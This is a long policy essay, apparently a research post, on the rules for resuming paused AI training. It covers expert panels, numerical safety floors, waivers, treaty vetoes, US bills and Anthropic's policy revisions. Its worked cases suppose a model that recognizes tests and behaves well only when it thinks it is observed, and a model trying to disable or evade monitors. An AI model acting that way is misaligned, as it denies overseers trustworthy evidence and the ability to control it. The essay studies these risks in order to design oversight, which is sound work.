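Local politics explains only part of the eight years. In 2021, the regulator learned that an employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter a control room and that TEPCO had left faulty intrusion detectors unrepaired. It barred the company from moving nuclear fuel at the plant from April 2021 until December 27, 2023, about a third of the time between the design approval and the governor's decision. TEPCO also had to finish construction and obtain further approvals. By mid-2024, it had loaded fuel into Unit 7 and completed its main checks, so the final wait for consent lasted about 17 months.

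The governor considered questions that the regulator did not decide. Niigata examined the causes of the Fukushima accident, its effects on health, and how residents would evacuate if there were an accident at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The regulator does not approve evacuation plans. On January 1, 2024, an earthquake on the nearby Noto peninsula blocked roads and damaged houses where people might have sheltered, which made the question of evacuation more urgent. The national government later agreed to pay for better evacuation roads in Niigata.

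Before the governor gave his consent, TEPCO also promised the prefecture 100 billion yen, roughly $650 million. The money doesn't make a reactor safer, though it may be fair compensation for bearing a risk on behalf of Tokyo, which uses the electricity. A body that can expect such an offer has a reason to delay its consent until the offer comes.

The delay also led TEPCO to switch reactors. Unit 7 missed an October 2025 deadline for anti-terrorism facilities, so the company restarted Unit 6 instead. TEPCO started the reactor on January 21, 2026, halted the startup a day later after an alarm in the control-rod system, and restarted the reactor on February 9.

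Unlike the Whaling Commission, Niigata eventually consented, probably because its objections could be met. TEPCO and the national government could improve security, evacuation roads and payments, whereas whalers had no way to satisfy a country that opposed whaling on principle.

### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The first condition is scientific and the second is political, but the statement doesn't name a body to decide whether either has been met. It also doesn't say who would count as a scientist, who would ask the public, or how much agreement would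 be enough.

The share of experts who must agree strongly affects how often a safe system passes. Suppose a system is safe, and each of 20 experts has an independent 95 percent chance of recognizing this. All 20 will agree only about 36 percent of the time, but at least 18 will agree about 92 percent of the time. A unanimity rule would therefore usually keep the ban in place, since one mistaken expert is enough to block its removal.

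Public buy-in is even harder to establish, because the answer depends on how someone asks. In Niigata's own survey in autumn 2025, about 60 percent of residents thought that the conditions for restarting the plant were not in place. The assembly, which had rejected a petition for a referendum earlier that year, still voted to support the governor's approval. Opponents and supporters could therefore disagree about whether the public had consented, depending on whether they relied on the survey or on the vote by elected representatives.

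The statement was a short public appeal, so it could hardly have included a voting procedure, and a precise figure might have put off some signatories. A law or treaty that copied its wording would need such a procedure.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty. The draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have countries prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval.

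The draft creates a Coalition Technical Body, which monitors training and updates technical rules, and an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Council also appoints and can recall the technical body's head, and it sets the budget.

MIRI's *Summary* describes an amendment process in which fundamental changes need only consensus on the Council. The United States and China must therefore both agree to lift the limits, but they could do so even if the technical body thought it dangerous. This protects each government from the other, but it doesn't protect everyone else from a mistake or a bargain that both make.

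An individual training run above the 10²² threshold also needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either may refuse or demand changes. The inspectors must check that the code uses only approved techniques, but the draft does not limit their objections to that ground. A country could therefore hold up a rival's medical model, though it could expect the rival to retaliate against its own projects.

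Stopping a training run is easier than starting one. The technical body can pause an approved run if it sees worrying capabilities or behavior, and the run stays paused until that body "deems it safe" to proceed. The test for resuming is the body's judgment, with no numerical floor.

Tightening the general limits is harder. The head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so one government's veto could restore a threshold that the experts consider too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 9 × 10²⁴, which is more than twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. The draft restricts research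 into algorithms to prevent this. If the restrictions did not fully work, a threshold that the Council could not agree to lower would provide less protection over time.

On when to relax the limits, Scher and colleagues write that "the exact details remain open to debate" but suggest four conditions:

- "a strong AI alignment research field" whose track record of solving such problems goes back years
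- "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence)
- effective controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution"

They add that world leaders may want progress on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. None of the conditions includes a number, though a required length for the track record would be easy to add. The conditions appear in the discussion of the treaty rather than among its obligations, so meeting all four would not oblige either government to agree.

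The draft says who can end the limits but doesn't require them to apply any test, so critics and defenders of such a halt are both partly right. Critics say it has no exit plan, while defenders can point to the four conditions, the amendment process and a review conference every three years.

Part of the dispute is about how hard the alignment problem is. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy, and that building more capable ones to help would bring back the danger. They expect a halt might have to last decades. Someone relying on automated safety research to end the pause will see the draft as an obstacle, since its limits would prevent developers from training the systems that might do that research.

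Either government can also withdraw without any safety finding by giving 12 months' notice. During that period, it must cooperate with measures to remove its capacity to build superintelligence. A small country might comply, but the United States or China would be much harder to compel, so each can weaken the other's veto by threatening to leave. Scher and colleagues recognize a related danger, that leaders who suspect a secret project elsewhere may abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

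### Who would approve under the US bills

Three proposals in Congress would give the US government power to block dangerous AI models. None had become law by early December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the act as a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee testing by independent organizations.

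The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

If officials can't decide, a model stays unreleased under MONITOR because it lacks approval, but under SAFE a model that meets the standards can apparently go ahead unless the Secretary acts. In both cases, one government department makes the decision. MONITOR would require the consent of a second body only if the independent testers' refusal were enough to block approval.

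Hashim and colleagues mention no numerical result that a model must reach under either proposal. SAFE comes closest to a numerical requirement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, require companies to specify and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could slow training, but it would not show when paused training is safe to resume.

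SAFE would also give the Secretary power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months. Without a standard for ending those orders, the first AI pauses under the law could begin before anyone had written the tests for lifting them. Its sponsors say the power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If an order could last only while a model met that description, it would have to end once the danger was no longer immediate, even if nobody had shown that the model was safe.

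The sponsors would let states adopt stronger protections. A state could therefore require its own approval as a second condition, and its legislature could choose any grounds for refusal.

The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Its July version, since revised, put the burden of proof on the government. A developer under an emergency order could ask for a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). This protects companies from arbitrary orders. But a challenged restriction would survive only if both the Secretary and the reviewers supported it, so either could end it. That is close to the either-or rule, which let the most unsafe systems restart in the earlier example.

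### What breaking a deadlock costs

The same example can show what happens when lawmakers try to prevent deadlock. Suppose two bodies must both consent, and their errors are independent. The first approves 10 percent of unsafe systems and 90 percent of safe ones. The second approves 20 percent of unsafe systems and 80 percent of safe ones.

| Rule | False resumption | Needless delay |
|---|---|---|
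| Both must consent, with no time limit | 2% | 28% |
| Silence counts as consent | 4.4% | 22.6% |
| Silence counts as refusal | 1.4% | 49.6% |
| A third body breaks ties | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Each body may consider only half of the dangers | 13% | 28% |

The rows on silence assume that the second body misses its deadline in 30 percent of cases. Counting silence as consent more than doubles the rate of false resumption, and a developer could raise it further by submitting thousands of pages shortly before the deadline. Under a similar rule in US merger law, companies can generally complete a large merger after a waiting period, usually 30 days, unless the government asks for more information or goes to court. The rule is reasonable for mergers because a court can later break up a company, but nobody can be sure of recalling a model that has escaped.

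Counting silence as refusal keeps the protection but lets either body block the end of the pause by doing nothing. A better time limit would require each body to answer with reasons by a set date, a requirement Niigata's governor did not face. A body that missed the date would have to go before a court or a public hearing while the pause continued.

Limiting each body to certain grounds for refusing consent can be the most damaging remedy. The last row of the table shows the results if every unsafe system has one kind of danger, which only one of the two bodies may consider, and the other body treats the system as it would a safe one. Needless delay doesn't fall, and false resumption rises from 2 to 13 percent because only one body now guards against each danger.

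The Whaling Commission's experience still supports some limits on the grounds for refusal. If its members had been allowed to refuse only over the state of the stocks or the quality of inspection, whaling countries would have known what they had to fix. An AI law could let both bodies object to any safety risk but bar refusals on other grounds, such as protecting a domestic company from competition. Either body might disguise such motives as safety concerns, so a court or another reviewer would need to examine its reasons. Some objections unrelated to measured safety are also legitimate. A parliament may refuse because it doesn't want machines to replace most workers, and a law that bars this objection should give the parliament another way to raise it.

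Publishing refusals leaves both bodies with a veto, lets the applicant see what to change, and exposes a body that gives a new reason each time. But it works slowly, if at all, against a body willing to bear the criticism. Hammond's resignation made the scientists' complaint public in 1993, and the moratorium was still in place decades later. Publication can also be dangerous in an emergency. If the UN had announced each refusal of air support at Srebrenica, Serb commanders would have known that they could advance.

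A tie-break by a third body reduces needless delay the most, from 28 to 7.2 percent. The table assumes that the third body is as accurate as the less accurate of the first two and makes its errors independently. False resumption still more than triples, because an unsafe system now needs approval from any two of the three bodies instead of from both of the original two. If one side appoints the tie-breaker, that side can in effect decide alone.

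Rival states may be unable to find a tie-breaker both would obey. MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council arbitrate disputes about violations, but in a dispute between the United States and China, the two founding members would be judging their own case. A mediator who could propose terms but not impose them would leave both vetoes in place. The mediator could also ask each government what evidence would change its answer, which the draft does not require either to disclose.

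## Which combinations keep decisions accountable and open to new evidence

If a government has said what evidence would change its answer, outsiders can see when that evidence arrives and the answer stays the same. A resumption test should hold decision-makers to a rule in the same way while letting the answer change with new evidence, but designs that do one of these well often do the other badly.

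Accountability here means that an outsider can tell whether the decision-makers followed the rule and, if they didn't, who departed from it. A researcher could check this by giving the published rule, the test results and the decision to several people who had no part in making it, and seeing whether they agree about what happened. Adaptation means that relevant new evidence can change the result in time. A researcher could check this by comparing the number of days between a finding and the decision it changes with how long the finding stays useful. For example, learning that a monitor was switched off is of little use once the training run it covered has finished.

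OpenAI adapted within weeks when it restored access to its long-running model, but no outsider could tell whether it had followed a rule. If training restarts automatically when a numerical threshold is met, outsiders can check that the rule was followed, but the decision cannot adapt to new evidence. Economists have studied this tradeoff since the 1970s, mostly for central banks and regulated companies.

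### Freedom up to a limit

In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmström considered a principal who has to rely on an agent who knows more than she does but wants something slightly different. She can't reward him for choosing well, so she can only limit the choices he may make.

Suppose a legislature wants to allow as much training as is safe. The safe amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the scale developers planned before the pause. Only a panel of experts knows the amount, but they have ties to developers and always want 30 percentage points more than is safe. The harm from a mistake equals the square of the gap between the amount allowed and the safe amount.

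If the experts choose freely, the gap is always 30 points and the average harm is 900. If the legislature ignores them and allows 50 percent, the average harm is 833. If it lets them choose anything up to 70 percent, the average harm is 540. The experts still overshoot by 30 points whenever the safe amount is below 40, but above that they hit the cap. In those cases the safe amount lies between 40 and 100 and averages 70, so the cap is right on average. In general, if the experts want *b* points too many, the best cap is 100 − *b*. Once *b* reaches 50, the legislature does best to fix the amount at 50 percent without consulting the experts.

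Later papers identified conditions under which this holds. Alonso and Matouschek show in *Optimal delegation* (2008) that the principal should permit a single unbroken range of choices if the agent's preferences are close enough to hers. Susan Athey, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe reached a similar answer for central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (2005). In their model, the bank knows more about the economy than the public does but is tempted to inflate. The best rule sets a ceiling on inflation and leaves the bank free below it, and the ceiling tightens as the temptation grows relative to the value of what the bank knows.

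A numerical floor with expert refusal has the same structure. The experts can allow less training than the number permits but never more, which limits them in the direction the legislature expects them to be biased. If they were instead biased toward refusal, because the public would blame them for a disaster but not for a delay, the same theory implies that the legislature should limit their power to refuse.

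### Breaking the limit at a price

The cap does the most harm when nearly all of the planned training is safe, because it forbids up to 30 points of it. An escape clause lets someone exceed the limit in such cases, but makes doing so burdensome enough that they won't do it routinely.

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can overrule the banker, but only by accepting a penalty it fixes in advance, which deters it from doing so over small disagreements. In an extreme shock, the government would accept the penalty, so the banker, anticipating this, gives way just enough to prevent an override. Overrides therefore never happen in the model, but the threat of one changes policy. This is a problem for accountability, because an outsider who counted the waivers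 of a safety floor might find none even though the experts had been softening their findings to keep a minister from issuing one.

In *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared (2020) show that if the burden of checking the agent's information is small enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent can act freely below the threshold, or ask the principal to check his claim and get whatever the facts justify. In the example, suppose an audit reveals the safe amount exactly but counts as much harm as a 10-point mistake, which is 100 on the squared scale. With the cap still at 70, audits are worthwhile only when the safe amount is above 80. They reduce the average harm, including the harm counted for the audits themselves, from 540 to about 473.

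Verification suits AI better than a fee or other fixed penalty. A developer that expects to earn billions from a restart would pay almost any fee, whether or not its system was safe. An audit costs the same either way, but it helps only a developer whose safety claim is true.

### Do these models fit AI experts?

The models assume that the agent, here the expert panel, knows the right answer. AI experts have better information than a legislature, but nobody knows how much a given AI model can safely be trusted with. If a panel's opinions are unrelated to that safe amount, a fixed number works better than giving the panel any discretion. The assumption that the principal, here the legislature, can't pay for results is more realistic, because no bonus could make a panel bear its share of the harm from a catastrophe.

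The models also assume a bias of known size and direction, but a real panel might include both someone who depends on developers for access and someone who has campaigned for a permanent ban. Anthropic tries to screen out some of the first kind when it selects outside reviewers. Its policy excludes reviewers with family or romantic ties to anyone at the company and warns against teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on continuing to work with Anthropic and companies like it. A team that depends mostly on such work could still be selected without going against that warning.

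Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers know this only because the review was published. If Anthropic had vetoed it, they might never have learned that it existed. For full external reviews, the policy includes a promise that reviewers may publish anything except confidential information.

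Halac and Yared's analysis fits an AI pause least well on verification. Their audit reveals the true state of affairs, but METR's 11-week study of Anthropic, which is about as close as anyone has come to auditing a developer's claims, did not. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained very unsure how to combine it. An escape clause should therefore work well for a claim an auditor can settle, such as that a monitor was off, but badly for a claim about what a model would do in a situation it has never encountered.

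Finally, the principal must keep to the limit after she learns what the agent wants. Governments and companies are poor at this. In February, Anthropic gave up its fixed trigger for pausing, and a board member contrasted the new flexibility with being tied "to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Odysseus had himself tied there because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens, and the ropes worked only because his crew refused to untie him.

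### Two cases

Suppose a resumption test requires 2,000 trial runs, and to meet the floor, testers must rule out a true failure rate of 1 percent or more with 95 percent confidence (one-sided). They can do so only if at most 12 runs fail.

In case A, the model fails 12 times. The upper bound is about 0.97 percent, so the developer narrowly meets the floor. But the experts think that the model recognized the test in some of the runs and behaved well because of it. They can't learn about its ordinary behavior from those runs. If there were more than about 60 of them, excluding them would raise the bound above 1 percent. Anthropic's August risk assessment lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models recognize evaluations more often than it believes, so a developer could not easily dismiss the experts' worry as unrealistic.

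In case B, the model fails 30 times, which puts the bound at about 2 percent, so the developer has clearly missed the floor. The experts trace 20 of the failures to a faulty test, which recorded a violation whenever the software timed out.

If the 20 failures are excluded because the test was broken, every other run on that test must be excluded too, since passing a broken test is not evidence of good behavior. Subtracting only the 20 failures and keeping all 2,000 runs gives a bound of 0.85 percent. But if more than about 300 runs used the faulty test, the 10 remaining failures are too many for the runs that are left, and the system misses the floor even if the experts are right about all 20.

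### Five designs

The cases come out differently depending on who may depart from the number and how:

| Design | Case A | Case B | Record left | Likely abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard floor, with expert refusal | Stays paused | Stays paused until a sound test gives a passing result | Score and a reasoned refusal | Refusing on a suspicion that nobody can test |
| Refusal and waiver, both with reasons | Stays paused | Resumes | Score and reasons for either override | Explaining away failures after seeing the score |
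| Refusal, but waiver only by supermajority and outside review | Stays paused | Resumes if both agree | Votes, dissents and the review | Choosing friendly members or reviewers |
| Hard floor that only a separate body can change, for future cases | Resumes | Stays paused until a sound test gives a passing result | Score and any public rule change | Writing a general change to suit one developer |
| Staged restart with automatic re-pause | Restarts on a small scale | Stays paused, unless the first stage has a looser floor | Log of every stage and stop | Hiding violations, or provoking them |

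The second design adapts fastest and gives the result the experts want in both cases. Its weakness is that the experts look for reasons after they know the score, and people who are allowed to overrule a number tend to find too many exceptions. In case B, they would probably find the timeout fault because they would look for an explanation of the 30 failures. If the same fault had hidden failures and produced a passing score, they might not have looked.

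Requiring a supermajority makes a panel less likely to grant a waiver on a bad argument. Suppose each of nine members independently accepts a bad argument with probability 0.3 and a good one with probability 0.8. A simple majority would accept about 10 percent of bad arguments and 98 percent of good ones. If a waiver needs seven votes, those figures fall to 0.4 and 74 percent. This large gain against bad arguments depends on the members judging separately. If they all rely on the same briefing from the developer, they may all make the same mistake, so the design adds an outside review.

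In the fourth design, the decision in the current case depends only on the number, and experts can only ask a separate body to change the test for later cases. An outsider could check every decision with simple arithmetic. But in case A, training would restart based on a result that the experts distrust, and their warning would help only with the next developer.

The hard floor with expert refusal handles case A correctly but is slow in case B, because the test has to be repaired and run again. If the system's true failure rate is 0.5 percent, it has a 79 percent chance of passing a fresh test of 2,000 runs and about a 99 percent chance of passing one of 5,000 runs, which allows up to 38 failures. The delay is probably only a few weeks, which is worth accepting to replace an argument about 20 failures with a measurement.

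### Changing the number and excusing a case

Case B can be resolved without a waiver, because a new test run applies the existing rule to better evidence. Testers should also check whether the fault hid any violations, and retest developers who passed with the same software. Doing both helps show that the panel is correcting the test and not just looking for a way to let one applicant through.

A waiver lets one system through, while a revision changes the floor, or how testers measure it, for every later applicant. Admitting the system in case B by revision would mean raising the limit from 1 percent to slightly more than 2 percent, and every later developer with up to 30 failures would also pass. Anyone who wouldn't accept that should doubt the reason for the waiver.

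It is therefore easier to hold people accountable for revising the floor than for waiving it. To revise it, they must change a single public text on a known date and defend the new number for future developers. Waivers can accumulate without any change to the text. After ten waivers, the written floor is still 1 percent, but a new applicant has good reason to think it doesn't apply.

However, a mistaken revision can do more damage than a mistaken waiver, because it releases every system between the old number and the new one rather than a single system. Some cases are also so unusual that a general rule written for one of them will fit the others badly. Both points support a slower and more demanding procedure for loosening a floor than for deciding a single case, but they don't show that the people deciding a case should be able to waive or revise the floor.

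Rule-writers can deal with some unusual cases in advance. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the draft treaty leaves room for carve-outs for particular activities, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Each carve-out would exempt a kind of work rather than a particular developer, and governments would ideally agree on it before anyone applied. Regulators would need to check that projects fit the carve-out, since a company could describe a general-purpose model as a medical one.

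Loosening a floor immediately for the developer that prompted the change is in effect a waiver. A looser floor should apply only to applications made after a fixed interval, perhaps 90 days, and only to new test results. A tighter floor can apply at once, because the risk is needless delay.

### How quickly a number has to change

Sometimes the only way to fix a threshold is to revise it. Scher and colleagues let negotiators modify the compute thresholds in their draft treaty after it took effect, and they kept the Executive Council small partly so that the council could make changes quickly. MIRI writes that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, so its limit of 10²⁴ operations would be a "gamble", and it favors a cautious number for that reason.

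Even if the gamble was sound when governments signed, better algorithms would weaken the limit. At the threefold yearly gain the draft cites, which MIRI thinks recent progress has far exceeded, adjusting the threshold 30 days late would allow about 1.1 times as much effective computation as governments intended. A six-month delay would allow 1.7 times as much, and a three-year delay would allow 27 times as much. Case-by-case discretion can't fix this, because training runs below the lower threshold need no approval, even as they grow more dangerous.

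A pause could also produce evidence for raising the threshold. MIRI suggests that if a halt had clearly stopped progress on algorithms and data, researchers might be able to reliably predict what a given amount of computation would produce, which they can't do while both are improving quickly. Under the draft's procedure, the threshold could be raised on that evidence if the United States and China agreed. But MIRI summarizes the rule by saying that the thresholds "can be modified as needed", and an outsider can't tell from that wording whether a particular change was justified.

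### Five versions in 134 days

Anthropic has shown how quickly a company can revise its rules. Anthropic put five versions of its scaling policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, with as few as 27 days between them. According to the changelog in the policy itself, Anthropic made these changes after the February rewrite:

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| April 2 | Reworded the threshold for automated AI research; stated that the company may pause in situations its commitments don't cover |
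| April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| May 26 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| July 8 | Reworded the threshold for automated AI research again; required public disclosure of redactions; reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full risk reports |

The April 29 changes strengthened oversight, and the July version increased transparency in some ways and reduced it in others, so the rules have not steadily weakened. Anthropic also keeps a good record of the changes. It leaves the old versions online with marked-up comparisons and gives reasons for most of the changes.

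The threshold for automated AI research is more troubling. It had three wordings in less than five months, so a developer that paused in March and applied to restart in July would have faced a different definition from the one in force when it stopped. In July, Anthropic specified that the threshold is not crossed if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stays constant or slows. It explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of self-reinforcing improvement, which a constant pace might not indicate. That is a sensible general reason, but the change also narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic has to treat its own models as highly capable.

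On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, that it had in the past failed to notice such an acceleration until after it occurred, and that it might rewrite the policy (Ghosts in the Machine, *Anthropic*, 2026). *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compared the definition published in July with METR's findings and argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted version. Accountability worked as it should here, because the published wording let someone outside the company hold it to its own definition. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, a day after publishing a safety assessment that concluded its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not. Zinner points out that both statements can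 be true, since the assessment concerned a single model and the announcement concerned the expected course of research.

Outsiders had much less information with which to check the facts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version put the speedup below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Readers of the public version could tell what the rule was, but not how close the decision had been.

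Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object first. Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic reworded the threshold to avoid crossing it, and it later declared the threshold met. But a company that both applies and revises a rule can't easily prove it acted in good faith. A separate body could do so more easily, and if it took 60 days to make a revision, including a month for public comment, the treaty's threshold would fall behind by a factor of only about 1.2.

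Such a body could record changes as Anthropic does in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One entry keeps the original wording of a goal from February 2026, with its target date and planned method of assessment, above an account of how the company met it in October. Anthropic judged its own success, but readers can compare the original goal with the result. Each revised floor should have a similar entry that gives the old number, the new number and the evidence for the change.

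### Restarting in stages

A decision to restart can cover only part of the training run. Finke expects an AI treaty to end through gradual increases in the computing limit, and distinguishes the conditions for each increase from those for ending the treaty. A developer could likewise resume training on a small scale and have it stop automatically if the system does worse than its tests predicted.

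Suppose the first stage consists of 5,000 monitored tasks, and training stops at the 39th failure, when the upper bound on the failure rate passes 1 percent. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent would trigger the stop less than 1 percent of the time. A system with a rate of 1.5 percent would almost always trigger it, typically after about 2,600 tasks. A single grave violation, such as an attempt to disable a monitor, should stop training immediately.

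This is most useful in case A, because the first stage would produce the records of ordinary work that a paused model lacks. If the 12 failures in 2,000 runs were representative, the experts would expect about 30 in the 5,000 tasks. If the 39th failure instead stopped training after about half of the tasks, that would support their suspicion that the model behaves worse when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. The experts should refuse even a small restart if they think the model could evade the monitors, because the stage would then produce another misleading score.

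An automatic stop also means that the developer has to apply again to continue, instead of somebody having to argue for halting an expensive run that is already under way. The stop should be beyond the developer's control, and a restart after it should require the same approval as the original restart. Otherwise, staff could explain away each alarm, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

A small stage can reveal only some risks. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on each task, 5,000 tasks carry a risk of about 0.5 percent, so the stage limits exposure but will almost certainly give no warning. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, so good behavior at 1 percent of the planned computation may not predict behavior at 100 percent. Each later stage therefore needs new tests, and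 the steps should be small where developers expect the largest changes.

Stages can also make experts less careful. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) showed that removing the middle options can make an adviser gather more evidence, because an adviser who knows little can no longer fall back on a compromise. A first stage is such a compromise, and a busy panel might approve it without studying the case. Giving the first stage a looser floor would add to the problem, because it would act as a standing waiver for every developer that missed the real floor. In case B, repairing the test is better.

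The stop can also be manipulated. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep a treaty's limits in place could deliberately cause AI incidents, and a rival could do the same to trigger another pause. Investigators would have to establish the cause before training resumed. Losing a few days to a false alarm is tolerable, but if the same rival can cause one every month, the developer needs better security or the trigger needs to change.

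### Bad measures and endless pauses

In the best combination for these two cases, every application must meet a numerical floor, and experts can still refuse one that does. A separate body can revise the floor for later applications, and the restart happens in stages. A faulty measurement leads to a new test instead of a waiver. There are two serious objections to this combination.

One risk is that a hard floor locks in a bad measure. Anthropic abandoned its fixed tests partly because better methods overtook them, and a floor written at the start of a long pause could easily be obsolete by the end. If the floor has become too easy, the experts can withhold approval immediately, without waiting for a revision. If it has become too hard, or measures something that no longer matters, safe systems are held back until the separate body changes it. That body should therefore have to review each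 test by a fixed date and whenever the experts report a fault, and to publish its reasons even if it changes nothing.

Some needless delay will remain. It would be largest if the only available test were hopeless and nobody could agree on a better one. A supermajority waiver with outside review might be justified then, but it would have to rest on evidence about the particular system, which would be hard to get without a good test. Finke raises the more attractive possibility of restricting dangerous capabilities directly, so that the limits would not need relaxing as safety improved. As Finke acknowledges, nobody has a way to specify capability levels that developers couldn't game.

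The other objection is that experts who can refuse a system but never waive the floor will make a pause permanent. With the error rates used earlier, a safe system has a 72 percent chance of passing both the floor and the panel. If each application were independent, only about 2 percent of safe systems would still be waiting after three attempts, though about 6 percent of unsafe ones would have passed. But a panel that refuses because of a settled belief will refuse every time, so a safe system could wait forever.

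The delegation models also suggest limiting refusals, since experts may lean toward refusing. A refusal could expire after six months unless the panel renewed it. In case A, the panel would have to say what would remove its doubt, such as a similar failure rate in tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work. If the developer then produced that evidence, the panel could refuse again only on a new ground or by showing that the evidence was defective, and a court could review whether it had done so. Training would stay paused in the meantime, even if the refusal expired, because restarting it by default would reward a developer for waiting out the panel.

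If the experts keep finding, on good evidence, that no developer can show its system to be safe, these limits won't end the pause, and it should continue. A legislature that wants training to resume anyway can repeal the pause by a recorded vote, leaving the experts' finding on record, instead of appointing a panel that will sign off on it.
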